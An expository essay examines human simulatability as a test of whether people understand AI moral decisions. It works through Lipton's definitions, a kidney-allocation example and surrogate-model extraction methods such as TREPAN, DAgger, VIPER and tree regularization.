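# Human simulatability as a test of whether a machine's moral decisions are understood

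## What does the test ask a person to do?

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input, work through the model's procedure in reasonable time and arrive at the model's output. The model may be a formula with a handful of weights, a list of if-then rules, or a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models understandable to people. It is attractive because anyone can check whether a person reaches the model's answer by following its procedure, whereas it is hard to tell whether people understand a model by asking them.

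The outputs here are moral decisions. A hospital program may choose which patient receives a scarce organ, and a driverless car's software may have to steer towards one group of people or another in an emergency. Such a system follows a moral policy, which is a mapping from situations to choices that affect the interests or rights of others. It does so even if nobody wrote the policy down, as when a network learns from thousands of past verdicts.

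In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) call a program an "artificial moral agent" if it makes moral decisions with some degree of autonomy. They count as moral any judgement, evaluation or choice that concerns matters like harm and fairness. Predicting whether an offender will reoffend and choosing a treatment plan both qualify, even if the program never uses the word "ought". They want people to be able to inspect such programs because someone has to find the errors, correct them and stop them from recurring.

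One could test a model by its accuracy, the share of cases in which its verdicts match those collected from people. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for interpretations precisely when such a score leaves out something they care about, and he counts ethics and legality among the things that developers struggle to write down as a quantity to optimise. He retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that had kept their risk low. Accuracy on the old records could not have exposed this fault, but a person who worked a few cases by hand and saw the risk go down each time the word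 "asthma" came up might well have noticed it.

Reproducing a decision also helps anyone who wants to dispute it. Lipton discusses the European Union's plans, as of 2016, to let people demand explanations of algorithmic decisions and contest them. He concludes that a useful explanation would have to give clear reasoning from claims that could turn out false, and a natural way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. A procedure that a person can run comes close to this. A patient who thinks the hospital has recorded the wrong date can put in the right one, run the procedure again and see whether the kidney goes to someone else.

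### Lipton's definition

Lipton first defines a transparent model strictly, as one that a person can contemplate all at once. He then gives a version that can be tested, in which the person takes the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training, such as the weights in a formula) and, in reasonable time, steps through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Simulatability in this working sense requires only that the person can step through the calculations. A person with a pencil can easily do that for a formula with 46 weights, but few people could hold all 46 in mind and see what they amount to.

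Lipton describes two other kinds of transparency that are easily confused with simulatability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method that produced the model. For a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), one can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

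Lipton is wary of decomposability for a reason that also applies to moral models. The weight on an input can change sign when the modeller adds or removes other inputs, so its meaning is less plain than it looks. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, a negative weight on "patient is over 60" in an organ-allocation formula might penalise age, or might only make up for something that another input has already counted. A person can work through the sum and get the right total without knowing which.

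Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one that depends on the total size of the model and another that depends on the computation needed for a single inference (one run, from input to output). The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, because each case follows only one branch. A tree with 20 levels contains 1,048,575 questions, but any given case passes through only 20 of them. At ten seconds a question, a person would need a little over three minutes to work through one case and about 121 days without a break to read the entire tree.

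Lipton also concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, although practitioners often describe them that way and describe neural networks as opaque by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. This seems right, and for moral policies it means that a system's use of explicit rules is no evidence that anyone can follow how it decides, since that depends on how many rules there are.

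Lipton grants that the word "reasonable" in the definition is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude. He also says that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. No one can step through the calculations in a transplant surgeon's brain, so anyone who made simulatability a condition for making moral decisions would have to rule out the surgeon as well as the network.

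### A kidney and two patients

Suppose that a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients, and that an opaque model chooses between them. Nobody can follow the model's calculations, so an engineer builds a copy, a simpler model meant to give the same answers. The copy reads:

*If the expected gain in life differs by five years or more, choose the patient with the larger gain; otherwise choose the patient with the longer wait.*

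Anna would gain 14 years from the transplant and has waited 2 years. Boris would gain 11 years and has waited 6. To simulate the copy, a person subtracts 11 from 14 and gets 3, which is less than 5, so the first clause does not apply. The kidney then goes to whoever has waited longer, which is Boris. The calculation takes a few seconds. If a doctor revises Anna's expected gain from 14 years to 17, the difference becomes 6, the first clause applies and the kidney goes to Anna. Boris can see exactly which number changed the decision.

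The person has reproduced the copy's output, which may differ from the original model's output in this case. An engineer has to measure the share of cases in which the two agree, called the copy's fidelity.

Even this short rule gives no answer if the gains lie within five years of each other and the two patients joined the list on the same day. A computer program would still return something, perhaps the patient who comes first in the file. A person who wants to work out the program's output in every case needs to know how it breaks such ties, even though the method may have nothing to do with any moral reason. English summaries of a procedure tend to leave out such details.

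The inputs pose a more serious difficulty. Waiting time is a matter of record, but "expected gain in life" has to be estimated, and in practice a second statistical model might well do it. If that model is opaque, the person who runs the rule starts from a number they cannot reproduce. They can then simulate only the last step of the policy, not the whole process that leads from two actual patients to a choice. Lipton makes a related point about decomposability, which he says rules out models whose inputs are highly engineered or anonymous. A test of simulatability therefore has to specify where the procedure begins, because even a two-line rule can depend on the output of a very large model.

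The rule also behaves in a way that working through single cases does not bring out. Add a third patient, Clara, who would gain 8 years and has waited 9. Between Boris and Clara the gains differ by 3, so Clara wins on waiting time. Between Anna and Clara they differ by 6, so Anna wins on gain. Boris therefore beats Anna, Clara beats Boris, and Anna beats Clara. If the hospital has to choose among all three by comparing them in pairs, the result depends on which pair it takes up first:

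- Anna against Boris, then the winner against Clara: Clara gets the kidney.
- Boris against Clara, then the winner against Anna: Anna gets it.
- Anna against Clara, then the winner against Boris: Boris gets it.

A person could apply the rule correctly to a hundred pairs of patients and never notice this, because they would reproduce the outputs one case at a time. Some morally important features of a policy appear only when someone compares several cases.

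### With the rules at hand, from memory, or by guessing

People use "simulate" for at least three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Under Lipton's definition, the person simulates the procedure step by step, with its rules or parameters in front of them, as in the worked case above. They need patience and arithmetic, but they don't have to remember anything or have an opinion about why the rule is as it is.

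This task arguably draws the line in the wrong place. Programs use Monte Carlo tree search to play board games. From the current position, the program plays out many continuations, partly at random, records which first moves tend to lead to wins, and spends more of its later playouts on the moves that are doing well. After enough playouts, it plays the move with the best record. A person who could step through all of this in reasonable time would play as well as the program. No one can do this for a strong program, so tree search fails the strict test. Yet the description above covers most of how it works, and someone could learn the rest in an afternoon. A definition that groups tree search with an inscrutable neural network arguably misses what people wanted from the notion of transparency.

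The proposed repair is simulation after study, also known as "theory simulatability". The person studies the procedure for a few hours and then loses access to it. They get a pen, blank paper and some new inputs, and have to produce the outputs, however long that takes. Tree search passes because the person would know what to do at every point, even though a thousand playouts of fifty moves each, at ten seconds a move, would take nearly six days per decision. A neural network of any size fails because someone who had studied its weights for an afternoon and then handed them back would not know how to classify a single image. The test takes the parameters away to stop a person from passing by copying out numbers that mean nothing to them.

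An obvious reply is that a person could run any program on paper. A Turing machine can carry out anything written in an ordinary programming language, and a person with enough paper and time can carry out anything a Turing machine can. If time does not count, the network is as simulatable as the tree search. On this view, the real difference between them is compressibility, since tree search has a short description and the network, as far as anyone knows, does not.

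There is something to this, but it needs care. The standard measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A model might have a very short description in this sense that nobody could ever find, and such a description is no use to a person with an afternoon to spare. A variant called Kt complexity comes nearer. For an object $x$ and a fixed universal computer $U$ it is

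$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\,|p|+\log_2 t \;:\; U(p)=x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A systematic search through all programs would need on the order of $2^{Kt(x)}$ steps to hit on one that produces $x$, so the measure reflects how hard a description is to discover as well as how long it is. It also charges very little for running time: a million steps add only about 20 bits. That suits simulation after study, where the person may take as long as they like but has to carry the procedure in their head. It does not suit Lipton's test at all, since there a million steps is the whole problem. Of course, a person who studies a model does not search blindly through all possible programs, so this is at best a rough formal picture of what they do.

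Another reply is that a person could study the training recipe and then reproduce the network on paper from memory. The recipe consists of a training algorithm, a set of training data and some random starting numbers, which a computer generates from a short formula and a seed. This is possible in principle, but the person would have to memorise the seed and all of the data with its labels, which is out of the question for any realistic network. Even then, they would only have shown that they understood how the network was made, which is Lipton's algorithmic transparency, and not how the finished network decides between two patients.

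The loophole does expose a weakness, though, because the same appeal to memory counts against decision trees. Nobody can remember a million yes-or-no questions and their order. If a network fails because no one can memorize its weights, a large tree fails for the same reason, so only small trees pass. Defenders of simulation after study have had to concede this. A similar problem arises with a program that stores 10,000 past allocations and, for each new pair of patients, copies the decision from the most similar old case. The method can be described in one sentence, but a person with only blank paper can't reproduce the program's decisions, because the policy is in the stored cases.

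Either kind of simulation can be easy while the other is hard, and the difference between them roughly matches the one between Lipton's subtypes. A person can easily simulate a model step by step if one run is short, even when the whole model is large. Simulating it after study is easy if its description is short, even when a run is long.

| Procedure | What there is to remember | What one run involves | Step by step, rules at hand | After study, on blank paper |
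|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney rule | one sentence | two comparisons | yes | yes |
| Decision tree with 20 levels | about a million questions | 20 questions | yes | no |
| Monte Carlo tree search | about a page | thousands of simulated moves | no | yes, slowly |
| Neural network with 104,000 parameters | 104,000 numbers | about 104,000 multiplications | no | no |

A patient's lawyer could check one allocation by following the 20-level tree, because a single run is short. The tree would be of little help to a hospital ethics board that wants to know in advance what sort of decisions the system will make, because the board needs a short description of the whole policy.

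A simulatable model could still be superhuman. The argument from tree search claims otherwise, on the grounds that a person can do whatever a simulatable model does. But training might turn up a very simple rule that no one had thought of, and a person who was given the rule could easily step through it and outperform every expert who lacked it. Deep learning does not usually produce such rules, but that is a fact about present methods and does not follow from the definition of simulatability. For moral policies, it is also unclear what "better than a human" would mean. A game has a winner, whereas the reference verdicts for moral data are usually people's own choices, and a model's verdicts that depart from them may be wiser or may just be wrong.

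Prediction, finally, is naming the model's output correctly by any means. Someone who has watched the kidney rule for a month may believe that it favours younger patients. They will often be right, because younger patients tend to gain more years from a transplant. But if the choice is between a 30-year-old with an expected gain of 12 years and a wait of one year, and a 45-year-old with an expected gain of 9 years and a wait of four, the rule gives the kidney to the 45-year-old and the observer gets it wrong. Prediction can also succeed without any insight. If the model chooses the longer-waiting patient in 80% of cases, a person who says "the longer wait" every time will be right 80% of the time. A score on a prediction task means little unless it is compared with this base rate.

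Vijayaraghavan and Badea discuss a "Moral Turing Test", on which two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs have the same moral status. They point out that a machine that had memorised a sufficiently varied set of moral verdicts would pass, but nobody could rely on it in a situation outside the set. Similarly, a person who has memorised a model's past answers can repeat them but can't be relied on to predict its answers in new cases. Both kinds of simulation are meant to exclude this person by requiring that the answer come from following the procedure.

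### Are clear parts enough?

Vijayaraghavan and Badea leave simulatability out of their account of the interpretability that moral agents need. They loosely rank forms of interpretability by how hard they are to build into an agent. An opaque model with no explanation is at the bottom, followed by explanations added to an opaque model after the fact, then algorithmic transparency, and finally decomposability, which in moral matters they take to mean an intuitive, step-by-step explanation for each major decision. As a minimum, they recommend guarantees about behaviour for a single-purpose agent, and decomposability as well for a general-purpose agent, at least for the task in question. They justify omitting simulatability in one sentence, saying that complete decomposability, with intuitive explanations for all parameters and all output decisions, "subsumes simulatability".

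A person may be able to explain any part of a model but not run it in reasonable time. Such a model is decomposable without being simulatable, so the test is not redundant. Even if each of the million questions in the 20-level decision tree were in plain English and concerned something any nurse would recognise, no one could hold the whole tree in mind or operate it from memory. A single case still takes only 20 questions, though, so a weighted sum with 50,000 inputs is a clearer example. Every input could have a sensible name and a sensible weight, but at ten seconds per multiplication, one decision would take nearly six days.

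Conversely, a person can simulate a model whose inputs and weights have no explanation. Suppose that a formula multiplies one number by 3, subtracts twice another number and chooses the first patient if the result is positive, and that the hospital keeps the meaning of both numbers secret. A child could simulate this model, so a model can be simulatable without having explainable parts, just as it can have explainable parts without being simulatable.

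Perhaps the phrase "and output decisions" is meant to close the gap. If every decision comes with an explanation that a person can follow in reasonable time and use to derive the decision, then the agent is simulatable. But on that reading, "complete" already includes simulatability, so the claim is true by definition. It is also hard to reconcile with a later passage in the same paper, where Vijayaraghavan and Badea say that the fundamental limitation of decomposability is oversimplification, because explanations are simplified representations of the model and lose something. An explanation that leaves things out will sometimes imply a different decision from the one the agent makes, and a person who relies on it will then fail to reproduce the output.

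Their decision makes more sense given that they treat interpretability as a debugging tool. A developer who wants to know why the kidney model has started to neglect patients from one region will learn more by looking for the faulty part than by recomputing whole decisions by hand. Requiring simulatability would also have excluded every general-purpose agent on the market, and those are the systems that worry them most. But a person who has had every part of a model explained may still be unable to simulate the whole.

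### Ten seconds a step

A rough calculation is enough to show how far the larger models are beyond what a person could work through by hand. It assumes ten seconds for each multiplication, including writing down the result, counts each parameter once and ignores everything else.

A model for driverless-car dilemmas might take 46 counts as inputs (the number of adults on one side, the number of children on the other, and so on), multiply each by a weight and add the results. A person who spends 10 seconds on each count would need 460 seconds, or about 8 minutes, to work out one decision, which almost anyone would consider reasonable.

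A neural network with 104,000 parameters is tiny by present standards, though large enough to learn a good deal about people's moral choices. A person would need 1,040,000 seconds to work through one of its decisions, which is about 12 days around the clock or 36 eight-hour working days. Whether this is reasonable depends on the purpose. A donated kidney keeps on ice for about a day, so nobody could check the decision before the surgeons had to act on it. For an inquiry into a disputed death, 36 days of clerical work is not absurd, since courts have spent longer on less serious matters.

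But the calculation assumes a clerk who never makes a mistake. If the clerk gets 999 multiplications in 1,000 right, the chance of a faultless run is about 95% for the sum of 46 counts and about one in $10^{45}$ for the network. Many mistakes would be too small to change the final choice, so the clerk might still name the right patient, but they could never be confident of having followed the model's procedure.

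The language models that people now ask for moral advice are on another scale altogether. Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because anyone can obtain its parameters: the French company Mistral published them in October 2026 and puts the total at about one trillion. Only a fraction of them take part in any one step. According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), a report in a Brazilian business magazine, the technical documentation at the model's launch gave 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones. At ten seconds each, 49 billion multiplications take about 15,500 years. Anyone finishing today would have had to begin during the last ice age, and they would have produced a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. (The model card for the downloadable version gives about 52 billion active parameters, as news.at's *Mistral Large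 4* reports, which makes it 16,500 years.)

Lipton's two subtypes also apply to this design. The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and according to news.at it uses only four of them at each step, plus one that is always in use. As with the decision tree, a single run uses a small part of the whole. The clerk would need some 333,000 years to go once through all 1.05 trillion parameters, more than twenty times as long as to produce one token. Using fewer experts lowers the company's electricity bill, but even one token would take the clerk far longer than a lifetime.

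The time for one step grows by a factor of about a billion between the 46 counts and the language model, from about 8 minutes to 15,500 years. People may honestly disagree by what Lipton calls "several orders of magnitude" about how long is reasonable, which might stretch the limit from 8 minutes to 12 days, but not to thousands of years. Even at one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 1,500 years per token. When the original model is this large, a person can work through a moral decision by hand only on a copy.

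## How is a copy that a person can follow made from an opaque model?

An engineer can copy an opaque model without understanding it, as long as they can query it. They choose some cases, record the model's answer to each, and fit a much simpler model to those answers. They then prune this copy, removing parts that improve its agreement with the original too little to justify their length, and measure how often the two agree on new cases. The literature often calls the original the "teacher" and the copy the "student" or "surrogate".

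### Copying the kidney model from eight answers

Suppose the engineer gives the hospital's kidney model eight pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient would gain more years from the transplant. The table shows how many more years that patient would gain and how much longer the other patient has waited. A negative number means that the patient who would gain more has also waited longer.

| Pair | Lead in expected gain (years) | Extra wait of the other patient (years) | The original model chooses |
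|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | the other patient |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | the larger gain |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | the larger gain |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | the other patient |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | the larger gain |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | the larger gain |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | the other patient |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | the other patient |

Pair 1 is Anna and Boris, and pair 2 is the same two people after the doctor has raised Anna's expected gain to 17 years.

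The engineer wants the copy to be a small decision tree, so they need a first question. Any question splits the eight pairs into a "yes" group and a "no" group. A copy with only one question gets the most pairs right by giving each group its most common answer, and the engineer counts the pairs it gets wrong.

| Candidate first question | Errors among "yes" | Errors among "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
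| No question, same answer every time | – | – | 4 |
| Is the lead at least 5 years? | 1 (pair 8) | 1 (pair 5) | 2 |
| Is the lead at least 7 years? | 1 (pair 8) | 2 (pairs 2, 5) | 3 |
| Has the other patient waited longer? | 3 (pairs 2, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Has the other patient waited at least 3 years longer? | 2 (pairs 2, 3) | 1 (pair 4) | 3 |

The five-year question does best, but a threshold of 4.5 or 5.9 years would have made the same two errors, because none of the eight pairs has a lead between 4 and 6 years. Someone who reads "five years or more" in the finished copy might think the hospital had adopted it as a principle, when it only reflects a gap in the engineer's list. More queries in that gap would narrow down the threshold.

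The engineer then repeats the search inside each group. Among the pairs with a lead under five years, asking whether the other patient has waited longer removes the remaining error. Among those with a larger lead, asking whether the other patient has waited at least ten years longer makes the tree match the model on pair 8. The tree now has three questions and reproduces all eight answers.

Pruning the ten-year question leaves the two-clause kidney rule, which gets pair 8 wrong. A question that rests on a single example is often fitted to noise, so pruning it would ordinarily be sensible. Here, though, the engineer can test the original model by holding the lead at eight years, raising the other patient's extra wait from six years to ten, and seeing whether the answer switches. They can then repeat the test with other leads. If the answer switches consistently, the original makes an exception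 for people who have waited a very long time, and pruning would hide that exception from everyone who relies on the copy.

### Measuring agreement

The three-question tree agrees with the original on all eight pairs, but the engineer built it to do that. To measure fidelity, they need $n$ new pairs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{copy}(x_i)=\text{model}(x_i)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two choose the same patient and 0 if they don't. If they agree on 184 of 200 new pairs, $F$ is 0.92.

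The engineer still has to compare this with the base rate $b$. If the original chooses the patient with the larger gain in 75% of the pairs, $b$ is 0.75 and the corrected figure is

$$\frac{F-b}{1-b}=\frac{0.92-0.75}{1-0.75}=0.68.$$

So the copy's agreement with the model is about two thirds of the way from that of a constant answer to perfect agreement. If the base rate were 0.90, the same 92% agreement would give a corrected figure of only 0.20.

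Neither formula determines which pairs the engineer should draw, and that choice can matter more than the correction. Suppose the copy agrees with the original on 99% of ordinary pairs but on only 40% of pairs in which one patient has waited at least ten years longer. If 2% of the hospital's pairs are of this kind, a random sample gives a fidelity of about 97.8%. If the engineer instead makes them half of the sample, the same copy scores 69.5%. A hospital that wants to forecast next year's allocations should use the 97.8% figure, but the 40% figure is more relevant to a patient who has waited twelve years.

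### Reading the weights, or only asking for answers

Researchers were turning neural networks into rules long before deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988, followed by a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline and a recent revival. Most methods suit shallow networks. Researchers still commonly classify them by how much they use the network's internal workings, a scheme from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's internal units and their weights. Pedagogical methods use only the network's answers, as the engineer did with the eight pairs. Eclectic methods also examine the units, but their rules link inputs directly to outputs.

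A decompositional method derives a rule for each unit of the network. Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no facts about the first patient. One unit adds 3 if this patient would gain at least five years more, 2 if they have waited longer and 2 if their tissue matches well, and it switches on if the total exceeds 3.5. Any two of these facts are enough, but one is not, so the unit's rule is "at least two of the three". The engineer does the same for every other unit and then substitutes the rules into one another until they link the original inputs to the final choice.

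The search for sufficient combinations quickly becomes impractical, since a unit with 46 yes-or-no inputs has about 70 trillion subsets to consider. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, proposed comparing a unit's weights with templates instead. Each template is a region of possible weights that corresponds to one symbolic expression, such as "at least two of these three". Decompositional methods also lose precision because they assume that each unit settles into discrete values such as on and off, while a real unit may output 0.4.

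A neural network can also be converted into a decision tree without approximation, using a method presented in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020). For a network made of rectifiers, which are units that either pass on their total or output zero, the tree could test each unit in turn to see which of the two it does. Once this is known for every unit, the rest of the network is a weighted sum. But the tree is no easier for a person to follow than the network, because 30 such units allow up to about a billion combinations, and each test requires the person to multiply and add the unit's inputs, just as the network does.

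TREPAN, a program from the mid-1990s, builds a decision tree from a trained network without using the network's weights. As Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, it uses the network to classify any case it needs. An ordinary tree-learning program has only a handful of examples for each branch near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates more cases that would reach the branch and has the network classify them. It therefore considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any question, although one of the data sets, on heart disease, contained only 303 patients.

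To decide where to extend the tree, TREPAN gives each branch a score:

$$\text{score}=\text{share of cases that reach the branch}\times(1-\text{fidelity on the branch})$$

A branch that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 5% of cases and agrees on only half scores 0.025, so it is split later. In the experiments the tree could have at most 15 questions, so a branch with a rare kind of case might never be split. This order is reasonable if every disagreement matters equally, but rare emergencies are often what people most want to understand about a moral policy.

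The 15-question limit is a judgement call meant to keep the tree readable. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that it is hard to define formally when a set of rules is small enough, and that the answer differs between experts and laypeople. TREPAN's questions can also be compound, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?", so the number of questions understates how much a person has to read. In finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, its trees averaged 10 questions containing 36 conditions. C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data, needed 155 questions with one condition each.

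Craven and Shavlik tested the copies on four tasks. The table gives fidelity to the network, followed by accuracy on the true labels.

| Task | Copy's fidelity | Network's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene starts) | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
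| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The reported results include no base rates, so it is unclear how much of each fidelity score a constant answer would have achieved. On the promoter task, the copy matches the truth more often than it matches the network. There are only two possible labels, so whenever the copy and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network is 3 points more accurate overall, so the network is right in about 8.7 of those 14.3 points and the copy in about 5.7. Those 5.7 points help someone who wants to classify DNA, but they are still failures for someone who wants to know what the network will do.

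### Distillation

In every row of that table, the tree that learned from the network beat the C4.5 tree that learned from the data, by almost 11 points for heart disease. This improvement is the main attraction of distillation, in which the engineer trains a copy on the original model's answers instead of on the true or human ones. The copy can do better this way even though the network's answers contain mistakes that the real labels do not. According to Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the key insight behind distillation is that deep networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a good small tree may exist that a learning program would never find from the raw data but can find with the network's help.

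Moral data might suit this method well. Two people who see the same pair of patients often choose differently, so a tree trained directly on their verdicts may include questions that only reflect who happened to be asked. A network trained on many verdicts can even out these differences and give the tree one consistent answer per pair. The network will also pass on any prejudices it has learned, and it should, because a tree that corrected them would mislead anyone using it to find them.

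Distillation is nearly the same procedure as pedagogical rule extraction, but the term also covers copies that are themselves neural networks, only smaller and needing less computation. A person would still need 12 days of arithmetic to work through one decision of a distilled network with 104,000 parameters, so a distilled model is not necessarily one that a person can follow.

### When one decision leads to the next

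So far, this section has treated the original model's decisions as separate. In many systems, though, each action changes the situation in which the next decision is made. A driverless car that steers slightly left must make its next decision from a slightly different position. The kidney model's decisions are also linked, because a patient who doesn't get today's kidney is still on the list tomorrow.

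Small disagreements then add up. If a copy agrees with the original on 98% of steps and the errors are independent, the chance that it matches the original on all of fifty steps is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The expected number of errors is one, but it can be much larger if an error takes the copy into situations it was not trained on. In the worst case, where the copy never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number is about 19.

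The choice of cases also causes mistakes when an engineer trains a copy on the original's logged actions, because the log covers only situations that the original reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a copy with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on logged situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps once it acts for itself. Roughly, the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may spoil up to $T$ later steps.

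The pruned kidney rule would have this problem. Suppose the original makes an exception for people who have waited ten years longer than their rivals. The original gives these people kidneys, so its logs contain few of them and the pruned copy scores well on the logs. If the hospital used the copy instead, it would pass them over whenever a rival had a lead of five years or more. They would stay on the list, their waits would grow, and the copy would decide more and more of the cases on which it differs from the original.

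The remedy of Ross and colleagues is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the original act, record each situation with the original's action, and train a copy on the records.
2. Let the copy act and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the original what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier ones, train a new copy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.
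5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that does best on a validation test.

In the kidney example, the copy would have to act on a simulated waiting list, not on real patients. Under certain assumptions, Ross and colleagues prove that one of the copies has a total penalty of at most the original's plus about $uT\epsilon_N$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any copy of the permitted kind achieves on the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total penalty if the original takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to put right, $u$ is small and the extra penalty grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. The guarantee is weaker than it looks for anyone who wants a short tree, because if no tree with 15 questions comes close to the original, DAgger will not produce one that does.

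Bastani and colleagues found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary, and designed VIPER to shrink them. VIPER also collects the situations that the copy reaches, but it pays more attention to those where a wrong action would be expensive. It uses the original's own estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how well things will go after action $a$ in situation $s$. If $V(s)$ is the estimate for the action that the original actually takes, then the situation's weight is

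$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the original's choice and the worst alternative. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to this weight and fits an ordinary decision tree to them. On the video game Pong (with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels), a simplified version of Pong and the task of balancing a pole on a cart, its trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores. They were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's.

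A tree of this size is also easy for a computer to check. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that their tree never loses the simplified Pong, but found a starting position from which it does. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. Agreement on sampled cases, however many, could not have proved that the tree never loses.

It is less clear whether a person can follow such a tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not simulatable in Lipton's sense because people cannot do the computations themselves. This seems too strong for a single action. In a balanced tree with just under 1,000 nodes, a person answers nine questions to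 reach an action, which takes about a minute and a half at ten seconds each, though a lopsided tree may require many more. The objection is much stronger if the person must reproduce the whole policy from memory after a few hours of study.

VIPER raises a different problem for moral policies, because it is designed to produce a copy that gets good results rather than one that agrees with the original as often as possible. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one simple copy disagrees with the original on only a small fraction of steps but receives no reward, while another disagrees on almost every step and receives nearly the full reward. VIPER's weighting favours the second copy. That is the right choice for balancing a pole, but a person who used this copy to predict the original's decisions would get almost all of them wrong.

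VIPER also weights each pair by the original model's own estimate of how much the choice matters. Suppose the kidney model assigns a value of 10.1 to giving the organ to Anna and 10.0 to giving it to Boris. The weight is 0.1, so VIPER will rarely draw the pair. A pair with values of 14 and 4 has a weight of 10, so VIPER draws it a hundred times as often. Close calls still matter to Boris, even if they make little difference by the model's estimate, and they are probably the decisions that patients will dispute most.

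Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object to how VIPER gathers its data. Some of the situations that the copy reaches would never arise under the original, yet they influence the shape of the tree. A copy might use three of its fifteen questions on situations that the original always avoids. Li and colleagues therefore train only on the original's logs and weight each possible action by how much better or worse it is than the original's usual result. For small trees, they add a penalty for any disagreement with the original.

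I think the dispute turns on what the copy is for.

If the copy is to replace the original, it has to handle the situations its own decisions lead to, so it should be trained on them, as in DAgger and VIPER. If the original keeps making the decisions and people use the copy only to understand them, every step starts from a situation the original has reached. The copy's errors then don't compound, and it should be judged by how often it agrees with the original in those situations. The 36% chance applies only when someone runs the copy for fifty steps to predict where the original will end up.

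*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distils an agent into a tree with DAgger, takes the one branch that applies to the current situation and has a language model turn it into a prose explanation. One of the agents is a simulated engineer that clears rubble from a building where victims may lie hidden. It either removes rubble as soon as it finds any or explores every room first. In the second case, the branch consists largely of questions about unexplored rooms, so a reader can see that the agent is passing over visible rubble to keep searching. This is close to a moral policy, since the order of work affects who gets help first. However, the agents in the annotated tests followed hand-written heuristics, which are presumably easier for a tree to copy than a trained network is. The prose explanation also comes from another opaque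 model, so a person who wants to reproduce the decision would do better to work from the branch itself.

### Training the original to be easy to copy

If small trees copy a network badly, the engineer can change the network. Mike Wu and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), under the name of tree regularization. During training, a program repeatedly fits a decision tree to the network's current answers and counts how many questions the tree needs for an average case. Training then minimises

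$$\text{prediction error}+c\times\text{average number of questions},$$

where the constant $c$ sets the price of complexity. On the eight kidney pairs, the three-question tree always asks two questions. The pruned tree asks one question in four of the pairs and two in the others, for an average of 1.5. A network that made no exception for long waiters would therefore pay a smaller penalty, and with a high enough $c$ training would remove the exception from the original itself. An engineer who prunes a copy only hides the exception, whereas here the patients would actually lose it.

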